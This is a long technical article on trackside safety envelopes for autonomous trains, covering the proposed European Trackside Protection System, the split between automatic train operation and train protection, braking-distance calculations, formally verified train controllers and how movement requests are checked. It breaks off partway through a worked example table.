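# Trackside safety envelopes for autonomous trains: checking proposed movements, correcting or stopping the train, and restarting

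## What a trackside safety envelope is and which systems take part

A train's safety envelope is the set of positions, speeds and track conditions within which the railway can still keep that train safe. The envelope is trackside when equipment outside the train holds these limits. This equipment consists of signalling computers, often in a control centre, and the devices along the line that report to them. It checks each movement that an automatic system proposes, both before the train sets off and while it runs. If it finds a problem, it can lower the train's speed, shorten the distance the train may travel, or stop the train. No adopted railway standard uses the name "trackside safety envelope", but several systems with separate jobs share the function. The easiest way to tell them apart is to follow a single request.

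### From the plan to the brake

Europe's Rail, the European Union's research partnership with the rail industry, is specifying a common trackside control system. *Traffic CS System Concept* (Chadwick, Golebniak and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. A traffic management system issues an operational plan that sets a train's path and times. A separate computer, the Plan Execution System, tests whether the plan is feasible and breaks it into a timed series of requests, so the train doesn't make the requests itself. For example, if a train has to go 2 km further along a main line, the Plan Execution System first sends the requests to move the points (the movable rails that send a train one way or the other), because they take time to move. It can request the 2 km of track later.

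Both kinds of request go to the European Trackside Protection System (ETPS), the safety-critical core of the design. ETPS checks, among other things, whether it has already reserved any of the requested track for another train and whether the points lie correctly, including those that keep stray vehicles from running into the train's side. If a check fails, ETPS rejects the request and sends nothing to the train. If every check passes, ETPS reserves the track. The reservation is a movement permission, which EU-Rail's *Traffic CS Technical Design Decisions* (2026) defines as a "safety-checked allocation of infrastructure to a specific train movement". ETPS uses it to derive the movement authority, a radio message that permits the train to run as far as a stated location. The reservation can extend past that location to include a buffer in case the brakes perform worse than expected.

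On the train, the message reaches the on-board unit of the European Train Control System (ETCS), the European standard for train protection, which enforces the limits sent from the trackside. According to *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (2026), the unit can apply the brakes but not the power. The power is controlled by the driver or by automatic train operation (ATO), which drives in the driver's place. ATO receives its timetable and track data over a separate link. If the train is still going too fast as it nears the end of the 2 km, the ETCS unit brakes regardless of ATO's commands.

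After the trackside issues the authority, the train keeps sending position reports, and ETPS releases the track behind it and monitors the track ahead. Chadwick and colleagues give the example of a set of points within a train's authority that stops reporting its position. ETPS could then send that train an emergency stop message.

Most of this is still only a proposal, and EU-Rail's May 2026 document is a draft under review. Existing lines divide the work differently. An interlocking sets the route and locks the points, and automatic train protection (ATP) then keeps the trains apart. *Formal Methods in Railways* (2021) describes ATP as having a wayside part, which monitors where trains are, and an on-board part, which triggers the emergency brake if there is a risk of collision. ETCS is one form of ATP, and its wayside part is the Radio Block Centre. ETPS would combine the jobs of the interlocking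 and the Radio Block Centre.

### Why the driving system may be less dependable than the protection

ATO drives the train, while ATP protects it from unsafe movements. A fault in ATO alone can make the train late or uncomfortable, or stop it with its doors past the end of the platform. A fault in ATP removes the protection against the next mistake, so engineers hold ATP to a far stricter standard.

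They express the standard as a Safety Integrity Level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously. *Scaling a Blockchain-based Railway Control System Prototype for Mainline Railways* (2021) gives the range for SIL 1 as 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for each function. Each further level is ten times stricter, so the range for SIL 4 is 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. At the upper limits, a function running continuously would fail dangerously about once in 11 years at SIL 1 and about once in 11,400 years at SIL 4. The rates of separate functions add up, so a system with a hundred SIL 4 functions, each at its limit, could fail dangerously about once in 114 years. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drawing on work by Peter Wigger, gives the example of the Copenhagen Metro, where interlocking and speed control are SIL 4 and door management is SIL 3.

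ATO can have a lower level because ATP backs it up. EU-Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) uses this reasoning, counting ATP as an independent barrier against overspeeding when it works out how much of the required safety the automated driving functions must provide.

Evidence for SIL 4 is laborious to produce, so designers try to keep the part that needs it small. Chadwick and colleagues give this as the reason for putting only safety functions in ETPS and leaving the planning logic to the Plan Execution System, which needs only basic integrity. The Plan Execution System also checks requests against many of the same rules before sending them, to avoid refusals, but only the ETPS result counts.

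The difference in level matters most for software that learns from data. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* puts the usual target for AI models at 80–99% accuracy and says this falls well short of what the SIL standards require. Accuracy and hazard rates measure different things, but they can be roughly compared. A classifier that is right 99% of the time and judges one image a second makes 36 mistakes an hour. Most would be harmless, but SIL 4 allows no more than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. In a technical report that extends their submission to a 2022 safety conference, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska cite earlier work saying that the standards of the time expressly forbade AI-based software in any function above SIL 1. A learned system could therefore be considered for driving the train long before anyone could approve it as the protection system.

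### Doer and checker

*A Vision of Intelligent Train Control* (Flammini, De Donato et al., 2022) describes the division between ATO and ATP using a pattern from research on self-driving vehicles. ATO is the "doer", which drives the train and can have a low SIL, while ATP is the "checker", which is responsible for safety and has a high SIL. ATP defines a region of safe operating states and intervenes only when an ATO action would take the train outside it. It then blocks the action and brings the train into a fail-safe state, which on a railway usually means standing still. According to the abstract, ATP "can act as a safety envelope for intelligent operation", leaving the intelligent part free to optimise energy use, comfort and capacity.

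Flammini and colleagues credit the pattern to Koopman and Wagner (2018), *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, a paper about road vehicles. Koopman and Wagner (2016), *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, had already explained that developers cannot easily show that a machine-learning system will always behave safely, so they assign every safety requirement to a separate monitor written as conventional software. The learned part "usually works", and its failures affect how well the vehicle drives rather than whether it is safe. Koopman and Wagner report significant success in practice and mention an unmanned vehicle whose monitor shut it down for overspeed. They also warn that defining "safe" takes ingenuity. After a shutdown, a car still needs something to steer it to the side of the road, but a train doesn't need steering, so braking is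 enough for most faults.

For trains, the pattern is a design argument that depends on two conditions. First, ATO must be unable to overrule ATP, because otherwise a fault in the low-SIL component becomes a fault in the high-SIL one. ETCS satisfies this condition because its braking overrides ATO. It seldom has to in normal running, since ATO calculates one speed for keeping the timetable, one that respects the ETCS limits and one for stopping accurately, and drives at the lowest. Second, the checker must cover the hazard in question. If ATP has no information about a danger, the doer is the only safeguard, and the argument for giving it a low SIL no longer holds. The pattern can also reduce capacity, because a simple checker needs cautious limits and will refuse some movements that would have been safe. A more permissive checker needs more complicated logic, all of it at the high SIL.

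With a trackside envelope, the pattern of one system acting and another checking appears twice. The Plan Execution System proposes a movement and ETPS checks it. Then ATO drives and the on-board ETCS unit checks the driving. Flammini and colleagues treat ATP as a single block and do not discuss pairing the planner with the trackside system, but this is a natural extension. Chadwick and colleagues come close to describing this pairing when they write of commands executed "with a safe envelope supervised by the ETPS".

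### Grades of Automation, and the advantage of a fence

How much the checkers have to cover depends on who else is watching. Railways describe this with Grades of Automation (GoA), which Athar, Kamal and colleagues (2026), in *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems*, break down by task:

| Grade | Drives the train | Watches the track ahead | Handles doors and emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver, without ATP | Driver | Staff |
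| GoA1 | Driver, with ATP | Driver | Staff |
| GoA2 | ATO | Driver | Staff |
| GoA3 | ATO | Technical system | Staff on board |
| GoA4 | ATO | Technical system | Technical system |

Up to GoA2, a person in the cab watches the track ahead. From GoA3, this is no longer required, so the railway must either detect obstacles by machine or keep them off the track.

Metros took the second course. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), covers urban railways with an exclusive right-of-way, which means they share no track with road traffic. Many automated lines also have platform screen doors, which open only when a train is behind them. On such a line, a driver would see little that the signalling had not already detected. Fully automated metros have therefore existed for more than 35 years. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020)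 counted 64 GoA4 lines in 42 cities in December 2018, covering 1,026 km. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* gives 1,686 km for 2023, only 9% of all metro track. The operator RATP Dev counts more than 2,300 km in a study summarised by Railway PRO.

Open main lines run through farmland and forests, and have level crossings and platforms without doors. In 2022, Flammini and colleagues called ATO on such lines experimental, with GoA2 as the starting point. *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* (Claij, September 2026) reported that Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners had shown in a research project that GoA4 is technically possible on ordinary track. The ETPS specification currently aims at GoA1 and GoA2 and leaves driverless running for a later stage.

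The doer-and-checker argument is also weaker on open lines. Flammini and colleagues propose a scale of "grades of intelligence" alongside the GoA, in which an intelligent ATO inside a conventional ATP gives only partial autonomy on open lines. Full autonomy begins at the grade where the protection side also uses AI, for instance to recognise obstacles. This requires learned software on the protection side, where the SIL demands are hardest to meet.

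### What each side has information about

ETPS keeps an up-to-date record of its area, including the status of every train and set of points, which stretches of track are occupied, all movement permissions, and all usage restrictions, such as temporary speed limits or closures for repair work. A train has almost none of this information on its own. Its sensors can measure its speed and estimate its position, and any cameras cover the track within view. They cannot detect that points beyond the next curve are set the wrong way, or that a signaller closed the line a minute ago. Since a fast train may need more distance to stop than its cameras can cover, it has to get this information from outside.

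The trackside picture also has gaps and is always slightly out of date. Chadwick and colleagues note that a moving train will probably have left the stretch that ETPS shows it occupying before the next update arrives. When a train loses radio contact, ETPS has to keep its last known track marked as occupied.

A larger gap is in detecting anything that is not a train. Axle counters, a common device for proving a section clear, register only wheels, so they miss a tree across the rails or a person walking along them. ETPS could therefore check the 2 km correctly and still issue an authority that runs through both. Special detectors narrow the gap where a railway installs them. Chadwick and colleagues list avalanche detectors among the monitoring systems that could feed into the design, and describe how readings of high wind or fire could trigger a speed limit or a closure. The specification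 does not yet include a technical link for track workers, whose protection relies on manual procedures and usage restrictions. Otherwise, the trackside system can account for such a hazard only after somebody has seen and reported it.

Suppose the train is 300 m into its 2 km when ETPS registers a fault ahead. How well the envelope protects the train depends on what the trackside checked before letting it go and what it continues to check. It also depends on how the choice is made between a corrective action, such as a lower speed or a shorter authority, and an emergency stop. Once the train has stopped, protection depends on the conditions that must hold before it may move again.

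## The braking calculation behind the envelope, and what has been proved about it

When trackside equipment detects a fault ahead of a moving train, the options for stopping the train depend on its distance from the fault. If the train is far enough away, an ordinary correction stops it in time. At a shorter distance, only the emergency brake does, and at a still shorter one, no command can stop the train before it reaches the fault. School physics gives the distances that separate these cases, but hills, worn brakes and imperfect sensors change them. Since 2009, computer scientists have proved, under stated conditions, that a controller built on the same physics keeps a train within its limits.

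### Two brakes and three zones

Take a train running at speed v, whose brakes take effect after a delay t. The delay covers the time to detect the fault, check it, send an order by radio and build up brake force. Meanwhile the train travels v·t at full speed. The brakes then slow it at a constant rate b, so it stops after a further v/b seconds. Its speed falls evenly from v to zero, which makes the average v/2, and it travels v/2 × v/b = v²/(2b). The whole stopping distance is

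d = v·t + v²/(2b)

Doubling the speed doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

The service brake and the emergency brake have different values of b, so the formula gives two stopping distances. Suppose the train runs at 40 m/s (144 km/h) and the delay is 3 s. The train travels 120 m during the delay, whichever brake is used. The service brake, at 0.6 m/s², then needs another 1,333 m, for a total of about 1,453 m. The emergency brake, at 1.2 m/s², needs another 667 m, for a total of about 787 m.

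If the hazard is 1,500 m away, the service brake stops the train with 47 m to spare, so a corrective action is enough. The margin is thin, because at 40 m/s the train covers 47 m in 1.2 s. If the hazard is 1,000 m away, the train would reach the hazard at 23 m/s (84 km/h) with the service brake, but the emergency brake would stop it 213 m short.

At 700 m neither brake can stop the train in time. The delay leaves 580 m for braking. With the emergency brake, the speed u on arrival is given by u² = v² − 2b × 580 = 1,600 − 1,392 = 208, so the train arrives at about 14 m/s (52 km/h). The emergency brake is still worth applying, since it removes 87% of the train's kinetic energy before it arrives. With the service brake alone, the train would arrive at 30 m/s.

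The zone in which only the emergency brake is enough is 667 m long, and a train that doesn't slow down crosses it in about 17 s. Waiting for better information about a distant hazard therefore means losing the option of braking more gently.

A correction can slow the train without stopping it. If the train slows from v to u, the braking part of the distance falls to (v² − u²)/(2b). Our example train could slow to 20 m/s within 1,120 m on the service brake, so it can still meet a speed restriction in some cases where it has too little distance for a full service-brake stop.

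American freight railways have tried the same two-stage arrangement on board. Their train protection system, positive train control (PTC), normally stops a train with a "penalty" brake application. Brosseau, Moore Ede and colleagues (2013), in *Development of an Operationally Efficient PTC Braking Enforcement Algorithm for Freight Trains*, developed and field-tested an "emergency brake backup" to this. They also examined the forces that braking puts on the couplers between cars, which are one reason not to use the strongest brake every time.

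### What moves the thresholds

The example assumes flat track. On a 1% slope, gravity changes the train's deceleration by about 0.1 m/s². Downhill, the service brake's deceleration falls from 0.6 to 0.5 m/s², and its stopping distance grows from 1,453 m to 1,720 m. The emergency brake's stopping distance grows only from 787 m to 847 m, because 0.1 m/s² is a smaller share of its deceleration. A correction could handle the hazard at 1,500 m on flat track, but on this downhill slope the train needs the emergency brake.

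Air resistance and the added drag between wheel and rail on curves both help slow the train. Leaving them out of the calculation is cautious but safe, but leaving out a downhill slope is dangerous.

Brake force also takes time to build. On a long freight train with air brakes, a change of pressure must travel down a pipe from car to car. The European Union Agency for Railways' guide *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) gives worked examples with an equivalent build-up time of 2.5 s for a high-speed passenger train and 12.8 s for a slow-braking freight train. Computing time matters much less. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes a field demonstration with the supplier Thales in which a formal model, running live, controlled real trains and responded to each event in 0.03 to 0.14 s. At 40 m/s, a train covers less than 6 m in that time.

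Poor grip between wheel and rail (poor adhesion) limits the braking rate b. If wet rails cut emergency braking from 1.2 to 0.9 m/s², the stopping distance rises from 787 m to 1,009 m, and the train in the 1,000 m case no longer stops in time.

Measurement errors have a similar effect. If the front of the train may be 12 m further on than the estimate, every threshold moves out by 12 m. If the true speed is 3% above the measured 40 m/s, the emergency stopping distance grows by 44 m, most of it from the squared term. Sensors that count wheel turns can give wrong readings when the wheels slip or lock under braking. CLEARSY, a company that carried out a system-level proof for the Flushing subway line in New York, says in its presentation that accuracy matters for performance, but "knowledge of accuracy is paramount for safety". A train whose position is known only to within 50 m can still run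 safely if the calculation includes that 50 m.

### How ETCS allows for them

In ETCS the braking calculation runs on board, but much of its input comes from the trackside. The Radio Block Centre or other trackside equipment sends the location where the train must stop or slow, the gradients on the way there, and a set of national safety settings. The on-board computer adds the train's brake data and its measured position, speed and acceleration.

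The calculation starts at the target and works backwards. For each stretch of track, it adds the effect of the slope to the deceleration that the emergency brake can guarantee at that speed. Joined together, the stretches form the Emergency Brake Deceleration curve, which shows the highest speed at each point from which a train already braking at full force would still meet the target.

The computer can't wait until the train reaches this curve, because the brakes need time to build up. So several times a second it works out where it would have to command the emergency brake, allowing for the build-up, any acceleration still under way and error in the speed reading. It measures from the furthest point the front of the train could have reached. The result is the emergency brake intervention limit, beyond which ETCS overrides whoever is driving. Before the train reaches that limit, a driver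 in the cab sees an indication and a permitted speed, then hears a warning. ETCS can also have an optional limit at which it commands the service brake, early enough that the train never reaches the emergency limit. According to ERA, this option exists because frequent emergency braking can damage both train and track.

The guaranteed deceleration is lower than the rated one. For trains with fixed formations, ETCS computes it as

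guaranteed deceleration = rated deceleration × K_dry × [K_wet + M × (1 − K_wet)]

K_dry covers the scatter in brake performance on dry rails. Engineers find it by simulating many brake applications with random variation in the parts, then choosing a value that the train's braking will exceed with a stated probability. K_wet covers the loss on slippery rails and comes from field tests. The train operator is responsible for both values. The infrastructure manager chooses the probability and the weighting M, which runs from 0 (count the whole wet-rail loss) to 1 (ignore it), and the trackside transmits both to the train. The 2025 European standard EN 17997, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Railway applications* (2025), sets out how to derive the train's figures.

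DB InfraGO's *ETCS Nationale Werte*, the list of German values, sets M to 1.00 and the confidence level to 7, which means the brakes may fall short of the assumed deceleration in one application out of ten million. For one real passenger train, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German rail digitalisation programme, lists rated emergency decelerations of 1.24 to 1.39 m/s², a K_dry of about 0.75 at level 7 and a K_wet of 0.8. With those factors, the German settings reduce the 1.2 m/s² of the earlier example to 0.9 and move the emergency threshold from 787 m to 1,009 m. In a country that sets M to 0, the deceleration falls to 0.72 and the threshold moves to 1,231 m. At confidence level 9, K_dry for the same train drops to about 0.58, so raising the level from 7 to 9 adds slightly more distance than setting M to 0.

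ERA's worked examples show how large the final margins are. They all assume a 1% downhill slope, and the distances run from the driver's first indication to the stopping point.

| Train | Speed | Equivalent emergency brake build-up | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed passenger | 300 km/h | 2.5 s | 7,513 m |
| Three-coach passenger, own brake data stored on board | 160 km/h | 3.5 s | 2,107 m |
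| Same train, brake data converted from a single percentage | 160 km/h | 5.0 s | 2,464 m |
| Freight, faster brake setting | 160 km/h | 5.0 s | 2,961 m |
| Freight, slower brake setting | 100 km/h | 12.8 s | 2,189 m |

On the high-speed train, 1,083 m of the total is the distance travelled during the time allowed for a driver to react, which is 9 s before the permitted speed begins to fall and 4 s more before ETCS intervenes. The two passenger rows describe the same coaches, but one distance is 357 m longer because it describes the brakes with one general-purpose number, which ETCS converts using a formula and safety factors that have to suit many kinds of train.

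The target of one dangerous failure in a billion hours applies to the on-board ETCS equipment commanding the brake when it should. The guide also warns against the common mistake of applying this target to the brake itself. Even with a perfectly reliable command, a train overruns if its brake underperforms, which is why the safety argument depends so heavily on the K factors.

Some people in the industry have criticised the margins. *ETCS Braking curves*, from the Czech signalling supplier AŽD, began with a question from the company's ATO engineers about a train braking gently to a stop some 30 m short of its target. AŽD found that ETCS could intervene needlessly on such a train, and traced this to two overcautious assumptions in the curves. At a conference workshop, Marek and Bartholomeus (2024) asked whether ETCS could avoid using the worst gradient anywhere under the train and handle adhesion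 better. These issues matter in practice for a driverless train because its ATO has to brake without triggering an ETCS intervention.

### A controller with a proof

A controller can use a braking curve to decide when to act, but the curve alone doesn't show that the train will never pass its limit when the controller repeats that decision every second for hours. Engineers usually check this with tests and simulations, which can't cover the infinitely many combinations of speed, slope and train make-up. A mathematical proof covers every combination that fits its assumptions.

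Symbolaris' *Case Study*, an overview of this line of research, gives the simplest version of the braking calculation. If a train at position z, with speed v and braking power b, satisfies v² ≤ 2b(m − z), then it never passes m, the end of its movement authority. Dividing by 2b gives v²/(2b) ≤ m − z, so the braking distance must fit into the remaining track.

Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, extended the result in 2022 to something close to a real freight train. Their controller is of the on-board kind, and it supervises whoever or whatever drives. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, funded the work and supplied the motion model, in which the train's mass times its acceleration equals the pull of the locomotives minus four forces:

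- the force of the slope, which is negative downhill and so pushes the train on;
- the drag of curves;
- the brakes, whose force starts at an initial value and rises steadily to a maximum as air pressure works its way along the train;
- rolling and air resistance, with a fixed part, a part proportional to speed and a part proportional to speed squared.

Earlier proofs had each left out at least two of these effects. Kabra and colleagues point out that a controller proved safe without accounting for slopes or gradual brake build-up can be unsafe on a real line, since either may make the train decelerate less than the proof assumed.

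At each control cycle the controller makes one choice. It works out how far the train would travel if it accelerated as hard as possible until the next cycle and then braked to a stand. If the remaining authority is longer than that, the train may drive freely, with any acceleration or braking it is capable of. Otherwise it must brake. In the simplest version the distance is

S = v·T + ½(A + G)T² + (v + (A + G)T)² / (2(B − G))

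where T is the longest time between cycles, A the greatest acceleration from the engine, G the extra acceleration on the steepest downhill slope and B the braking that takes effect at once. The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check. The last is our v²/(2b) again, with the higher speed the train may have reached by then and a brake weakened by the slope.

### Why the check has to reach to the next check

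Suppose a controller checked only whether the train could stop if it braked now. A train on flat track at 40 m/s, with 700 m of movement authority left and 1.2 m/s² of braking available immediately, needs 667 m to stop, so it passes the check. If it then accelerates at 0.5 m/s² for one second, it has 660 m left at the next check and needs 683 m. The controller brakes at once, but the train still overruns by about 24 m. Both checks were correct for the moment they were made, but the first did not account for how far the train could travel and how much it could speed up before the second.

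With the full formula and T at 1 s, the controller requires 724 m and brakes at the first check. With T at 10 s, it requires 1,269 m. Kabra and colleagues put a typical reaction time at about 1 s but note that train controllers often keep a decision in force for 10 s, so the difference matters in practice. A trackside check that runs less often must likewise leave more room.

The proof shows that each control cycle preserves a condition. In the simplest version, the remaining authority must be at least v²/(2(B − G)), the braking distance on the worst slope. If the controller brakes, the condition still holds because the braking distance shrinks at least as fast as the remaining track. If the controller allows free driving, the condition still holds because the test against S has already ensured that enough track will remain at the next cycle, even in the worst case. Since the condition holds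 at the start, it holds after any number of cycles, and while it holds the train is inside its authority.

This version is safe but wasteful, because it treats every slope as the steepest on the railway and leaves out the braking force of the air brakes. Kabra and colleagues tightened it in three steps, with a new proof for each.

The refined braking formula first accounts for the track. Slopes and curves change gradually, so the current slope limits how bad the slope can be one cycle later. The slope the train will reach depends on its speed, and its speed depends on the slope, so the calculation uses the worst-case speed to bound the slope and then uses that bound to get a better speed estimate. It then accounts for the air brakes, with separate cases for when they are at full force, when their force is still building up, and when the train stops before they reach full force. Resistance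 was the hardest part, because the exact solution contains tangent functions, and no general procedure can decide whether formulas with such functions are true. The calculation instead uses a simple polynomial approximation that errs on the safe side only while the train is still able to accelerate. Outside that range, the controller uses the earlier formula.

The final theorem covers every train and track that meet the starting conditions. The train never reaches the end of its authority, whatever permitted accelerations the driver or driving system picks and however many cycles pass. The theorem-proving program KeYmaera X checked each step of the proof.

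The theorem leaves the choice of acceleration open during free driving, so it applies to a human driver, an ordinary ATO or a learned controller, as long as a monitor enforces braking when the test fails. *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023), a plain-language account of the project, calls this an envelope around control actions and distinguishes it from a movement authority, which is an envelope around positions. A trackside safety envelope is also an envelope around positions, and it needs something like the control-action envelope on board to keep the train within it.

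### Overshoot and undershoot

Kabra and colleagues also measured undershoot, the distance by which a train stops too early, because a controller that never lets the train move is easy to prove safe. Their main simulation ran a loaded freight train of 75 cars at 60 mph (97 km/h) through a dip, from a 0.5% downhill slope to a 0.5% uphill slope over 7,000 ft (about 2.1 km). They compared their controller with a baseline algorithm from earlier FRA research, which predicts the stopping distance by simulating the motion in small steps and then adds a safety offset.

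The baseline's numerical prediction was too short at 19 of the roughly 400 end points tested for the authority. At one of these, 7,910 ft from the start, the baseline with its offset stopped the train 2,021 ft (616 m) early, about twice the FRA research goal of 1,000 ft. Without the offset, it overshot by 9 ft (under 3 m). The verified controller, which uses no offset, began braking 1,759 ft later than the baseline with the offset and stopped 332 ft (101 m) early.

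Some of the sixfold reduction in undershoot comes from the simulation's set-up. FRA explains that PTC algorithms traditionally include an offset because many of the factors that affect stopping distance are uncertain. The simulated train behaved just as the model predicted, so the offset did little except make it stop shorter. On a real train, the verified controller would need a cautious value for braking power, which would cancel some of the reduction. The baseline algorithm was also old. By 2013, Brosseau and colleagues had added functions that adjust to each train's measured brake efficiency and pressure delay. The better-supported finding is that numerical prediction without an offset can fail even when every input is exact, as the 9 ft overshoot shows.

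Kabra and colleagues also simulated a crest with 3% slopes and locomotives too weak to hold the train on the downhill side. Their controller stopped 528 ft early and the baseline 1,539 ft early. Without its offset, the baseline overshot by 14 ft. The controller's result is good, but it comes from one simulation and isn't guaranteed, because the theorem only covers locomotives strong enough to hold the train on the steepest slope.

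### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem holds for whatever braking rate the engineers enter, and its most important assumption is that the train can achieve that rate. If they enter 0.9 m/s² and a train with worn pads manages only 0.7, the guarantee is void. Someone has to establish the rate by measurement, as ETCS does with its K factors, and the proof is only as dependable as that figure. Similarly, in guidance to FRA staff, Lauby (2020), the agency's chief safety officer, accepted computer models in place of live brake tests only where the railway had shown the model to be accurate.

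The controller also works with exact values for position and speed. A real controller would first have to add the sensor error, which is safe only if that error has a known limit. Each control cycle must also last no longer than T, or the proof no longer applies. The proof uses exact numbers, whereas a computer rounds them, and Kabra and colleagues left that gap for later work. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) closes it for a much simpler model by proving that code that uses rounded values preserves the basic condition that the braking distance fits into the remaining track.

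Kabra and colleagues keep the end of the movement authority fixed, whereas a trackside envelope may need to pull it back. Platzer and Quesel's earlier proof, in *European Train Control System* (2009), includes the trackside but uses simpler train physics. Their model lets the Radio Block Centre issue a new authority or an emergency message at any moment. They found that following the official specification directly gives an unsafe system unless one adds constraints that the specification doesn't state. Some constraint is necessary because no controller can obey an authority that ends inside the train's braking distance.

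Platzer and Quesel also proved that no two trains can collide if every train stays within its authority and the trackside never lets two authorities overlap. The on-board theorem establishes the first condition. The second depends on the trackside's logic and on correct data about the line. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* describes a way to check such data against the rules in the ETCS specifications. Nothing in the proof would reveal a wrongly entered gradient, which would go straight into the braking calculation.

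A lost message doesn't break the principle, because the train still stops at the end of its last authority, but it does keep new information from reaching the train. According to DB InfraGO, the on-board unit on German lines applies the service brake once the latest radio message is more than 40 s old. At 40 m/s a train covers 1,600 m in that time, more than either stopping distance in the first example.

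None of these theorems covers an obstacle within the authority, such as the fallen tree that axle counters do not detect, so a train can hit the tree even when its controller meets its specification.

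## How the trackside checks a proposed movement

Platzer and Quesel's proof that trains do not collide depends on the trackside never issuing overlapping authorities. In the European design, ETPS is responsible for preventing such overlaps. EU-Rail's draft of May 2026 describes ETPS's decisions in enough detail to follow a request from the first check to the release of the track.

### What a request contains

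The Plan Execution System first has ETPS set the points and any other movable track, including the parts that protect the train from the side. ETPS does not move any part that a train is standing on or that is already reserved for another permission. The Plan Execution System then requests the movement permission, specifying the train, the stretch of track, the speeds and the ETCS operating mode.

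Suppose a train's authority ends at km 10 of a line, and the plan takes it on to km 12. The new permission can have four parts:

- The permission extent is the track the train may run over. It ends at km 12, which becomes the end of the movement authority.
- The risk buffer is a further stretch, say 100 m, in case the train runs past km 12.
- The reserved path is all the track on which ETPS holds points and other equipment in place for this train. It can reach beyond the risk buffer.
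- A risk path is a way by which a stray vehicle could reach the train from the side. A permission can have several of these or none.

Two permission extents can never overlap, even when both trains run in the same direction. Reserved paths can overlap if the trains run in the same direction, so ETPS can hold a set of points for two trains that will cross it one after the other. Each permission places its own claim on the points, which stay locked until the last claim is gone.

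The end of the risk buffer goes into the movement authority as the "danger point", the furthest place the front of the train can reach without creating a hazard. With a buffer, ETCS can let a train approach km 12 at a low "release speed" instead of stopping it short. By the stopping-distance formula, a train that passes km 12 at 20 km/h and starts braking at 0.9 m/s² after a 3 s delay travels another 34 m, well within the 100 m buffer. EU-Rail lists factors that can affect the buffer's length, including speed, gradient, wheel grip and errors in measuring speed, but gives no formula. The Plan Execution System only proposes the buffer, so ETPS will need its own rule for deciding whether the buffer is long enough.

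ETPS also keeps the permission separate from the authority it sends by radio. If it can't send the authority, the permission stays in place and no other train can have that track.

### Which track counts as clear

ETPS treats track as clear only if it has proof. The proof comes from detection equipment along the line, which shows whether each section is occupied, and from the trains' position reports. Axle counters can also show which way a vehicle crossed the boundary between two sections.

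For each train in radio contact, ETPS records a "safe train extent", the stretch of track the train may be occupying. If a 200 m train reports its front at km 8, with a possible error of 12 m either way, its front could be as far forward as 8,012 m and its rear as far back as 7,788 m, so the extent is 224 m long. This assumes that the train has equipment to confirm that it is still complete. Without that equipment, some wagons might have broken away, so ETPS can't release the track behind the train until trackside detectors show that it is clear. ETPS can also trim the extent at either end when detectors show that a section is clear. Chadwick and colleagues accept that extents will be very long on a line with neither detectors nor trains that can confirm they are complete, which may be tolerable where traffic is light.

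Track occupancy data and the train's own reports seldom arrive together. A section may show as occupied before the train reports entering it, or the report may come first. ETPS has to reconcile the two without counting one train as two or losing it. Between reports, a moving train advances only onto track that its own permission already reserves.

Sometimes ETPS cannot match an occupied section to any train it is in contact with. The cause may be a parked wagon without a radio or a train whose driver has ended the session. ETPS then records an "unresolved trackbound object" over that track. If the object began as a disconnected train, it starts out as long as that train but may grow as far as the next clear section or the next known train, because the vehicle may have moved. EU-Rail leaves the rules for this growth, especially for runaway vehicles, to a later safety analysis. ETPS deletes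 the object when the section reads clear or when it can match the occupancy to a train that has connected. It can also delete the object through "sweeping", in which another train's passage shows the track to be empty, but EU-Rail has yet to work out the details.

Extending such an object further is more cautious but reduces capacity. In one of EU-Rail's examples, a train parks across a set of points and disconnects. ETPS marks only the branch the train was on, because marking both would obstruct movements on the neighbouring track. This is sound only while the points stay as they were and no other vehicle enters the section, so the axle counters have to detect any vehicle that does.

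### Protection from the side

Where two tracks converge, trains can touch before the rails meet. Engineers mark the stretch of each track where this could happen as a "fouling section" and record the two as a pair. If a train or a permission claims one section, ETPS refuses any conflicting permission on the other.

That rule keeps authorised trains apart, but it does not protect against a wagon rolling out of a siding, so ETPS also checks risk paths. For each fouling section that the train will cross, ETPS starts at the far end of the paired section and searches outward along the track from which a stray vehicle would come. If the track divides, ETPS searches every branch and has to find protection on each one.

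A search can end at points or a derailer set to divert the vehicle, at a buffer stop, at a train that has no permission to move because its ETCS unit holds it at a standstill, or at the risk buffer of a train facing the other way. The Plan Execution System may request that ETPS not use a particular set of points, for example because another train will soon need them. ETPS then searches further out for protection, which is still required.

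If ETPS finds no protection, it normally refuses the request. The infrastructure manager can relax this in several ways, each of which requires an assessment of the risk:

- ETPS may accept parked vehicles that it can't identify as the end of a risk path, where operating rules ensure that they stay put.
- It may stop searching after a set distance.
- It may accept an open risk path if the train passes slowly enough, typically at about 40 km/h.
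- It may skip the search altogether at a given location, for instance on a quiet secondary line.

The effect of the speed limit is the easiest of these to quantify. With the emergency brake and delay from the earlier braking example, a train stops in 85 m from 40 km/h, compared with 787 m from 144 km/h. The shorter distance helps avoid a collision only if a driver or detector notices the wagon. A driver might notice it, but a driverless train would need a detector, and without one the lower speed only makes the collision less severe. Two railways could therefore both comply with the ETPS specification and have quite different protection against hazards from the side.

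### One request, passed and refused

EU-Rail illustrates the checks with a train that must cross a set of points and then a movable bridge. The distances here are invented, but the logic follows the draft. Point 4 is at km 10.8 and the bridge is at km 11.5. The train's authority ends at km 10, and the Plan Execution System requests an extension to km 12 at normal speed, with a risk buffer to km 12.1.

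ETPS represents each way through a movable piece of track as a short section that is either "driveable" or not. Point 4 has a left-hand section, which the train needs, and a right-hand section. Only one of them can be driveable at a time, and neither is while the blades are moving.

| Check | State on record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the points and bridge set for the train? | Point 4 lies left, bridge is closed | Pass |
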